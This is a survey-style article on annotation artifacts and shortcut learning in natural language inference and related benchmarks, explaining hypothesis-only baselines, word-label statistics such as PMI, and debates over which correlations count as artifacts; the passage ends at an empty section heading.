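# Heuristics and annotation artifacts exploited by language models

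## Inference datasets, fine-tuning and right answers for wrong reasons

Language models learn many tasks from texts that people have labelled, and researchers then score the models on further examples from the same collection. That score can be misleading because the makers of the collection may have accidentally left clues in it, called annotation artifacts, such as a word that appears mostly under one label. A model can use these clues to predict the label without doing the task. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this behaviour, known as shortcut learning, as the use of simple, non-robust decision rules, and reviews a growing number of studies that find it in large language models. Much of the earlier evidence comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI).

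### The task and the people who wrote its examples

In NLI a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they relate. The correct label is entailment if an ordinary reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if the reader would conclude that it is false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. This standard is looser than logical proof. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of each label for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis is that the dock has at least three people on it, the neutral one is that the woman sells her sticks to support her family, and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

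The set comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They built it with about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, spread almost evenly over the three labels.

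Captions made it easier to tell whether two sentences refer to the same thing, which earlier annotators had no agreed way to decide. For example, "a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if both are about the same boat. When both sentences describe one scene, the reader can usually assume they are. As a result, the labels were fairly reliable. When Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases.

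Image captions cover only a narrow range of English, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI). Its 433,000 pairs have premises from ten kinds of source, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. The 387 workers got nearly the same instructions as before, which were to write one sentence that is definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that is definitely incorrect. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data, so the corpus has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five. Both corpora remain in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses them to evaluate large language models.

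Crowd workers who must write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory sentence for each premise fall into habits. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, and the quickest way to write one that follows from it is to leave out a detail. Adding a motive is an easy way to write a neutral sentence, such as one saying that a woman selling bamboo sticks is providing for her family. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions made these habits worse. SNLI's worked example showed two dogs running through a field and gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, and in the finished corpus "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most closely tied to entailment. The influence of the instructions is inferred from this match, since nobody collected a second corpus with a different example to compare. The evidence for the negation habit is clearer. Williams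 and colleagues found that 48% of MNLI development examples containing a negation were contradictions, where an even spread would give about a third.

The individual examples can still be correct. The sentence about the woman not taking money, for instance, does contradict its premise. The problem is in the dataset as a whole, so both teams' careful checks of individual labels could not reveal it.

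### How a pretrained model learns the labels

The usual way to build an NLI system changed in 2018, when *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model that became widely used in this research. Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model reads a large body of unlabelled text (for BERT, English Wikipedia and a collection of books, 3.3 billion words in all) and learns mainly by guessing the 15% of words that researchers have hidden. In fine-tuning, researchers continue training the same model on labelled examples of one task.

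For NLI they join premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a separator between them and a special marker at the front. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens. The vector at the front marker, call it $C$, stands for the whole pair. A new output layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$ with one row per label, and a function called softmax converts the three results into probabilities that add up to one:

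$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{premise}, \text{hypothesis}) = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top})$$

The output might be 0.08 for entailment, 0.12 for neutral and 0.80 for contradiction, and the label with the highest number is the answer. In the smaller version of BERT, $C$ has 768 entries, so the new layer adds only 2,304 weights to the roughly 110 million that pretraining has already set. Fine-tuning adjusts both the new and the pretrained weights. Devlin and colleagues went through each dataset three times in batches of 32 examples, and the larger BERT reached 86.7% on MNLI's matched test set, 4.6 points above the previous best. More recently, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents the same output layer as a way to get class probabilities in a single pass.

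What drives the adjustment is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. The standard choice is cross-entropy, the average over $N$ training examples of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label $y_i$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid \text{premise}_i, \text{hypothesis}_i)$$

A probability of 0.9 on the correct label adds about 0.11 to the sum, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Each training step adjusts the parameters to lower $L$ on the current batch. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so two models that output the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one compares the sentences and the other looks for negations. Any rule that fits most of the examples therefore lowers the loss, and a simple rule may lower it sooner. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large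 Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, attribute much of the problem to the combination of average-error training and skewed data, and note that models tend to learn easy features early in training.

A model can rely on a shortcut even when a legitimate feature predicts the label perfectly and would let it reach zero loss without the shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this with a simple example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples from two classes. One input always equalled the class, and another, ten times as large, agreed with the class in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 inputs were random noise. The model scored 100% in training but under 40% on data where the large input agreed with the class only 10% of the time, although the first input still always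 equalled the class.

When a straight boundary can separate the data, long training with cross-entropy loss pushes a linear model towards the smallest weights that clear a fixed margin on every example. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the model relied on the shortcut because a large input needs only a small weight to produce a large margin. The shortcut pointed the wrong way in a tenth of the training examples, and the model got those right by fitting their random noise, which did not help on new data. This result depends heavily on the shortcut input being ten times larger than the perfectly predictive one. Puli and colleagues chose that factor to imitate the finding that networks tend to learn shortcut features first, so their result shows how a model can come to prefer a shortcut over a perfect feature, but leaves open how large an advantage a word like "not" has inside BERT.

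### A rule that works until the data change

The same thing can happen with words. Suppose a dataset has only two labels, contradiction and entailment, and its writers usually used "not" to write contradictions. A typical contradiction pairs the premise "The bus left at noon" with the hypothesis "The bus did not leave at noon". Out of every 100 pairs, 50 are contradictions, 45 of them with "not", and 50 are entailments, 5 of them with "not". A model could ignore the premise and predict contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "not" and entailment otherwise. If it gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9, its average loss is about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each label a probability of 0.5.

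A second model, unlike the first, relates the two sentences to each other and gets 85% of pairs right whatever words they contain. Each model is tested on three sets of 100 pairs.

| Test set | "not" in contradictions | "not" in entailments | Accuracy of the "not" rule | Accuracy of the comparing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the training data | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90% | 85% |
| "not" equally common under both labels | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 85% |
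| Habit reversed | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 10% | 85% |

The rule scores higher on the ordinary test, so anyone choosing between the models by that score would keep the wrong one. It is easy to write examples that the rule gets wrong. Given the premise "The shop is closed on Sundays", it calls "The shop is not open on Sundays" a contradiction and "The shop opens every Sunday" an entailment.

The first row gives in-distribution accuracy, measured on test data drawn in the same way as the training data. The other two rows give out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data in which the artifact no longer holds. Du and colleagues define in-distribution data as satisfying $P_{train}(X,Y) = P_{test}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the label. For out-of-distribution data, the two probability distributions differ. In the invented case, the words are ordinary English throughout, but how often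 "not" occurs with a given label changes. Real models showed a large gap when Du and colleagues surveyed the field. For example, the smaller version of BERT lost more than 20% of its accuracy on out-of-distribution tests of language understanding.

MNLI's mismatched test set covers genres absent from the training data, so it tests whether a model can handle new vocabulary and style. But the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses under the same kind of instructions, so the artifacts appear there too. When Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, its accuracy was less than two points lower on the mismatched set than on the matched one. A good mismatched score is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use artifacts. Better evidence comes from a test set built to break the correlation between a cue and the label, such as HANS, a 2019 dataset aimed at models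 that judge entailment by shared words.

### An artifact in the data, a heuristic in the model

An artifact is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but does not determine the label in the task itself. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that a model uses in place of the intended one. The input property that the rule uses, here the presence of "not", is the shortcut feature. Counting words in the training set can establish an artifact, but establishing a heuristic requires observing what a trained model does.

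Early work often did not distinguish between the two. In 2015, Bowman and colleagues found that all their models wrongly answered entailment for a pair in which a dog bites a man in padded sleeves and the hypothesis reads "A man bit a dog". Williams and colleagues noticed that their baseline models did slightly better on sentences with negation and suggested that the models "may be tracking it as a predictor" of contradiction. The suggestion is reasonable, but a gain of two or three points could have other causes.

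A hypothesis-only model, which never sees the premise, can label 67% of SNLI correctly. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) doubted that models given both sentences rely on the same artifacts, and tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI. They then took 300 test examples that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. One hypothesis described a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, and the edited premise put her in the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

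A model that used only the hypothesis would have repeated its old answer every time. RoBERTa gave the new correct label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change. For the sixth, neutral to entailment, it did so in only 42%, which does not match the paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only score is a warning sign, because it shows that a model could ignore the premise but not whether it does.

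How much fine-tuned models attend to the whole input varies with the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the premise with one from a random other example. Two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral, so a model that had answered entailment or contradiction should change its answer. Models fine-tuned on MNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases. Models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage, changed theirs in 98% to 99.5%, even though that dataset also has strong clues in one part of the input.

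Elazar and colleagues point out that passing a random-swap test does not prove that a model avoids heuristics. A model that judges entailment by shared words would pass nearly every time, because two random sentences share few words. Their results do not contradict those of Srikanth and Rudinger, because Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI, whose captions are so similar that only 70% of random pairs were neutral in a sample they checked by hand.

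### Other tasks with the same problem

Inference is the best-studied case, but several neighbouring tasks have the same weakness. Fact verification is deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a claim; the main dataset, FEVER, takes its evidence from Wikipedia. Paraphrase detection is deciding whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. Question answering, as SQuAD tests it, is finding the part of a passage that answers a question. Toxicity classification is sorting comments into abusive and harmless ones. Coreference resolution is working out which person or thing a word such as "she" or "it" refers to.

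The natural order, whatever the task, is to inspect the dataset first to learn which clues it contains, then test the trained model on examples where each suspected heuristic gives the wrong answer. If the model fails, the next step is to find the cause, because a gap in the training examples calls for a different remedy from a limit of the model or a quirk of training. The remedy may change the data or the training method. It then needs checking on tests that weren't used to choose it, since a model can pass the test that prompted the repair and still use the same shortcut feature elsewhere.

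## Finding label clues in the training data

### Hiding part of the input

A classifier that receives only one of the two sentences in an NLI example should do little better than guess. Researchers can check this with a partial-input baseline, which *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes in four steps. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. The score means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which is about a third when three labels are equally common.

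Gururangan and colleagues built their hypothesis-only model with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as a bag of words and pairs of neighbouring words and otherwise ignores word order.

| Test set | Always the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Two other classifiers gave similar results. BERT, a stronger classifier, did somewhat better, reaching 70.1% accuracy when Feng and colleagues trained it on SNLI's hypotheses alone. A partial-input score is therefore a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels.

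Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets with a neural network that reads the words in order. The hypotheses in these datasets came from different sources. Crowd workers wrote them for SNLI and MNLI. For the others, either a program generated or paired the sentences and people only labeled them, or researchers converted a dataset built for another task into pairs of premises and hypotheses.

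| Dataset | Source of the examples | Commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written by workers | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MNLI (matched, development set) | written by workers | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SciTail | judged by workers | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | judged by workers | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| ADD-1 | judged by workers | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | judged by workers | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged by workers | 42.4% | 42.4% |
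| SPR | converted | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | converted | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| DPR | converted | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only model beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its relative gains were largest on the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote, but SPR, whose hypotheses were not written by people, also contains clues. On SPR, the model even beat the best published result for systems given both sentences (80.6%).

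The hypothesis-only model succeeded on SPR partly by using ordinary knowledge. A hypothesis such as "Experts were sentient" is true whatever the premise, while one that calls a campaign sentient is always false. Poliak and colleagues do not call this wrong, but the dataset is meant to test a different inference. FN+'s creators replaced one word of a sentence with a possible paraphrase, and a bad replacement often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the model had correctly labelled as entailed and found that 88% were grammatical. Of 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were. A high partial-input score therefore shows that the label is predictable, but not which clues make it predictable.

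### Counting words

The simplest way to find out is to count which words occur with which label. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word}, \cdot)\; p(\cdot, \text{class})}$$

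The numerator is the observed joint probability of the word and the label, and the denominator is the product of their overall probabilities. PMI is zero when the word and the label are independent, and positive when they occur together more often than they would if independent.

Rare words can rank too high by pointwise mutual information (PMI), so Gururangan and colleagues first added 100 to each word-label count. Suppose the three labels are equally common and a word occurs in three contradictions and nowhere else. Its raw PMI with contradiction, using natural logarithms, is 1.10. Another word that occurs in 900 contradictions, 50 entailments and 50 neutral hypotheses is a much better clue, but its raw PMI is only 0.99. Adding 100 to each count lowers the rare word's PMI to about 0.02 and the common word's to about 0.84.

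| Label | Words that favour it in SNLI or MNLI | Likely habit of the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, least, various | replacing "dog" or "guitar" with a general term, or an exact number with a vague one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, first, favorite, because | adding a plausible detail or motive that the premise lacks |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat | denying the premise, or changing its activity or animal |

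SNLI's worked example may have influenced how annotators wrote neutral hypotheses as well as entailed ones. Its neutral caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", adds a purpose, as many neutral hypotheses do. "Cat" probably became a sign of contradiction because so many of the photos show dogs.

Poliak and colleagues used a simpler statistic, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label, $p(l \mid w) = \mathrm{count}(w, l)/\mathrm{count}(w)$. In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. Three of the ten words most indicative of contradiction were forms of "sleep", because captions usually describe an activity that a sleeping person is not doing. In MPE, where the hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most common label, nearly all of the top words had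 shares between 0.50 and 0.67.

No single word accounts for the classifier's 67% accuracy on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the words most strongly associated with a label are not very frequent, so the classifier must combine many weak clues. Length is one of them. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Annotators' habit of leaving out a detail also seems to explain why 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis-only model cannot detect this last pattern because it does not see the premise.

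PMI and the label share rank words but give no threshold at which a skew counts as an artifact. A later measure, the z-statistic, provides one.

### Easy and hard test examples

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to divide each test set into easy examples, which it labelled correctly, and hard examples, which it did not. They then trained three of the best NLI models of the time on the original training data, with both sentences of each example, and scored each model separately on the easy and hard examples.

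| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI matched, all | MNLI matched, easy | MNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The models had the premise for every example, but they scored 21 to 30 points higher on the examples that fastText could label without it than on the rest. They would have had no obvious advantage on those examples if they had ignored the clues in the hypothesis and only compared the two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on annotation artifacts.

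The gap is good evidence that the clues helped, but it probably overstates how much. An example can be hard for fastText because its wording is unusual or its label debatable, which would also make it hard for a model that reads both sentences. DIIN also got 72.7% of SNLI's hard examples right, far above the one third expected from guessing, so it was certainly using the premise. Gururangan and colleagues warn that using the split to clean data, by deleting the easy examples, can create new artifacts.

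### What a partial-input score leaves open

A low score can be falsely reassuring. Feng and colleagues showed this with two altered versions of SNLI. In one they copied each example three times, gave the copies the three different labels, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model now meets the same sentence under all three labels and cannot beat chance, yet any model with the whole input can simply read the answer. A premise-only model would expose this trick at once, so in the other version they split the answer between the sentences. They added one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis, and the combination determined the label:

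| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label, but the pair determines it. A model that memorised the nine pairs of code words would score 100% without understanding either sentence.

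Feng and colleagues then looked for a clue of this kind in the real SNLI. They gave the hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had got wrong. In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise ends in "camera". The model predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly predicted contradiction when it was also given "camera". The most similar training examples were contradictions in which a child smiles at a camera.

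Feng and colleagues treat the noun as an artifact because it looks useless to a person. That is open to dispute, since people tend to smile for cameras and the task allows a noun from the premise as evidence. The two altered datasets support their point more firmly, as does SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers rejected any wrong answer that a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers could spot too easily. BERT still solved SWAG easily when given the full input.

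A high score from a model trained on hypotheses alone can cause false alarm, as Srikanth and Rudinger showed by editing premises. Their RoBERTa reached 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% when trained only on hypotheses. Even if the full model solved every example that the hypothesis-only model did, it must have solved at least 70% of the examples that model missed.

Srikanth and Rudinger also tested a related task in which a third sentence makes an uncertain hypothesis more or less likely. They edited 300 of its examples to flip the right answer without changing the third sentence, and RoBERTa gave the new answer in about three quarters of them. A bag-of-words model with the full input got only 24.3% of these right, and 16% of the edited SNLI examples. Its scores were low partly because Srikanth and Rudinger had chosen examples that either this model or the restricted RoBERTa originally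 labelled correctly. Still, the contrast shows that two models trained on the same flawed data can depend on its clues to very different degrees.

The same distinction matters for newer systems, such as judges that look for the error in the recorded run of an AI agent. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether such a judge uses a cue by moving the cue in the record while leaving the error in place, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. It also measures accuracy, since a judge may depend on a cue without following it directly.

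### Datasets that language models wrote

Many dataset makers now ask a language model for examples instead of paying crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. They trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each collection and on the matching part of SNLI.

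| Who wrote the hypotheses | Labels the authors agreed with (300 pairs) | Hypothesis-only BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7% | 72% |
| Llama-2 70b | 89.7% | 91% |
| Mistral 7b | 83.7% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% |

GPT-4's labels were about as reliable as the crowd workers', but a classifier could predict almost all of them without seeing the premise, mainly because GPT-4 repeats phrases. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total, and Mistral wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. Contradictions written by thousands of crowd workers are more varied.

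The label clues in the models' hypotheses also resembled those in the crowd workers'. A BERT classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's versions. Some of the overlap may come from the prompt. "Sitting" and "couch" were associated with contradiction in Mistral's data, and the contradiction in SNLI's worked example is "The pets are sitting on a couch". SNLI may also have been in the models' pretraining data. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to check this with models whose training data are public, but those models could not write accurate entailments. The generated hypotheses shared few words with the originals, which rules out wholesale copying.

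These models date from 2023, and newer ones might vary their wording more. A prompt that asks for variety might also help, since Proebsting and Poliak deliberately kept the old instructions and did not filter the output. Their result shows a risk of unfiltered generation, but it isn't an estimate for every model-written dataset.

### Truthfulness and fake-news benchmarks

Two audits from 2026 apply the same procedures to tasks where the label is supposed to depend on facts. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Namjoo and colleagues hid the questions and reduced every answer to six numbers: how many negations it contains, whether it opens with one, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how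 long those words are, and how varied they are. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. They kept both answers to a question on the same side of each split between training and test data, so the classifier was never trained on one and tested on the other.

Negation accounted for most of the classifier's performance above chance. "No" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Namjoo and colleagues measured the effect with the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, which is 0.5 by chance. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.592. Part of this signal is legitimate, because a question about a misconception often has a negative answer. However, a model could score just as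 well by preferring negative answers to every question.

The same six features gave very different results on 13 other benchmarks. They reached an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones that a language model wrote. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so length is almost enough to identify the label. The features reached 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark built in a similar way, but only 0.509 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

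MNLI scored 0.641 and SNLI 0.591, the reverse of their order in the 2018 fastText results. SNLI's clues lie mostly in content words such as "sleeping" and "outdoors", which the six features do not cover. A low score from such an audit therefore shows only that the listed features are weak clues to the labels, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge.

To test whether classifiers pick up cues such as negation, hedging and length, researchers trained a small classifier on the internal representations of each of nine language models to separate TruthfulQA's true and false answers. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of a true one. Five of the nine did worse than chance. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7%, compared with 63.4% on 131 new pairs with naturally worded answers. Because all nine classifiers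 were trained on TruthfulQA, the results show what a model can learn from the benchmark, but not whether a model that only answers the questions uses the same cues.

Metadata can leak the label as well. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular fake-news corpus that combines 21,417 genuine Reuters articles with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only each article's subject field, and none of its text, got a perfect F1 score of 1, meaning it made no errors, because the real articles all carry one of two subjects and the fake ones carry six others.

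The text contained two more leaks. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles were also in the training set. Removing the subject field, the agency name and the duplicates only lowered F1 from 0.9935 to 0.9814. After Verma also deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, F1 was still 0.926. A list of words that give away the label would not help much here, because the clue is the news agency's overall house style, which is spread over thousands of small choices.

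Training and testing on different subjects exposed the problem better. Verma used average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones without a fixed cut-off. A simple linear classifier fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, fell from 1.0000 to 0.871 and scored below the linear model in all five repeated runs. DistilBERT's F1 on held-out articles from the training subjects was 0.9995, so the usual check before deployment would have missed the problem.

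Finally, Verma tested the classifiers on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The classifiers' AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and all of them were less accurate than a rule that calls every statement real. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while the corpus articles average 415, so the change of format must explain some of the drop in performance. Verma suggests testing on full articles from other publishers to separate the effect of format from that of the new source.

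## Deciding which correlations count as artifacts

Counting words shows which features predict a label, but not which of them a model should ignore. In a collection of film reviews, for example, "amazing" appears mostly in positive ones. This pattern reflects how people write reviews, but a model that learns it may still misread "The trailer was the only amazing part." Whether "amazing" is an artifact depends on what the dataset is for, and researchers disagree about which correlations should count.

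### Comparing the dataset with the task

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, define an artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in $\mathcal{D}$ but not in $\mathcal{D}^*$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the dataset's makers sampled from, usually through crowdsourcing or some rule of thumb, and $\mathcal{D}^*$ is the ideal distribution for the task that the model should learn. Sampling from $\mathcal{D}^*$ is expensive, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining that well-trained experts carefully label a random sample of the texts that the model will be used on.

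By this definition, "amazing" is not an artifact for a model that will sort real film reviews, because the correlation holds in those reviews too. In NLI, by contrast, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes negation words as correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

The definition is only as clear as the choice of $\mathcal{D}^*$, as one of Pezeshkpour and colleagues' own cases shows. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 IMDb film reviews, which sometimes include a rating such as "8/10", and tested it on 100 reviews that did. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions. Subtracting it from 10 changed 34%, and replacing it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones changed 38%.

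Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the rating in a film review an artifact because they assume that the task is to infer sentiment from prose that does not state the answer. That assumption suits a test of reading, but a film site would have little reason to share it. People put ratings in their reviews, and the ratings usually agree with the text, so the correlation also holds in the reviews that the site would want to sort.

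### Treating every single-word correlation as an artifact

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a stricter rule that does not require judging each word separately. They define a competency problem as a task in which no feature on its own carries information about the label. With two labels, $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. For example, knowing only that a review contains "amazing" should leave positive and negative equally likely. Any feature that breaks this condition in a dataset for such a task is an artifact.

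Gardner and colleagues argue that the meaning of a text lies in how its words combine. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence and does not judge a review from that word alone. The correlation therefore reflects how often reviewers use a word, not an understanding of what they wrote. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to sort reviews accurately should exploit it. Their rule is for datasets that are supposed to measure understanding "and (presumably) to train" it, so they are less certain about training.

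They also concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and they mostly use single words. Two of them later applied the rule more narrowly. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, use it only for NLI and for deciding whether two questions are duplicates, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial. Both tasks ask about a relation between two texts, so it is hard to see why one word should settle the answer. The rule is harder to justify for sentiment, because words such as "amazing" do express it.

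### How a mild habit skews the labels

Gardner and colleagues model the habits of dataset writers as rejection sampling. In their model, a writer draws examples from an unbiased pool, where the two labels are equally common among examples that contain a feature. If an example contains the feature and has label 0, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. The writer keeps all other examples. If the feature is the word "amazing" and label 0 is a negative review, $r$ represents how reluctant the writer is to use "amazing" in a negative review.

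Let $f$ be the share of the pool that contains the feature. A single draw gives the feature with label 1 with probability $f/2$, and the person keeps it. It gives the feature with label 0 with probability $f/2$, and the person discards that example with probability $r$. After a discard the process starts afresh, so the probability $P$ of ending up with the feature and label 1 satisfies

$$P = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{f}{2 - fr}.$$

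The probability $Q$ of ending up with the feature under either label includes the label-0 examples that survive:

$$Q = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{f(1-r)}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}Q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = \frac{2f - fr}{2 - fr}.$$

Dividing $P$ by $Q$ gives the share of examples with the feature that have label 1:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i = 1) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

Suppose a fraction $r$ of the negative reviews containing "amazing" are discarded, while all the positive ones are kept. If the candidate reviews containing the word are split evenly between positive and negative, the positive share of those that remain is 0.5 when $r = 0$ and rises to 1 as $r$ approaches 1. For example, if $r = 0.1$ and there are 1,000 such candidates, all 500 positive reviews remain but only 450 negative ones do, so the positive share is 500/950, or about 0.526. This share doesn't depend on how often the word appears or on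 the size of the dataset.

The dataset's size affects only how closely the observed share $\hat{p}$ follows this value. Over $n$ occurrences of the feature, $\hat{p}$ has the variance of any proportion:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{1-r}{(2-r)^2\, n}$$

The variance formula published by Gardner and colleagues squares the fraction $(1-r)/(2-r)^2$. This looks like an error, since for $r = 0$ it gives $1/(16n)$, while their own significance test uses $1/(4n)$. Their conclusion holds with either formula, because both variances shrink as $n$ grows while the centre stays at $1/(2-r)$. With $r = 0.1$, the standard deviation is about 0.05 after 100 occurrences, too large to reliably detect a skew of 0.026. After 10,000 occurrences it is about 0.005, and the skew is easy to detect. More examples from the same process therefore make the estimate of the skew more precise but do not reduce the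 skew.

Gardner and colleagues offer rejection sampling as a rough approximation of the examples people produce, not as a description of how people write them. The approximation covers many known dataset biases. They expect that hiring more writers would help where the writers' habits differ, since one person's reluctance can offset another's. It would not help with shared habits, such as those that come from reading the same instructions.

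### A significance test

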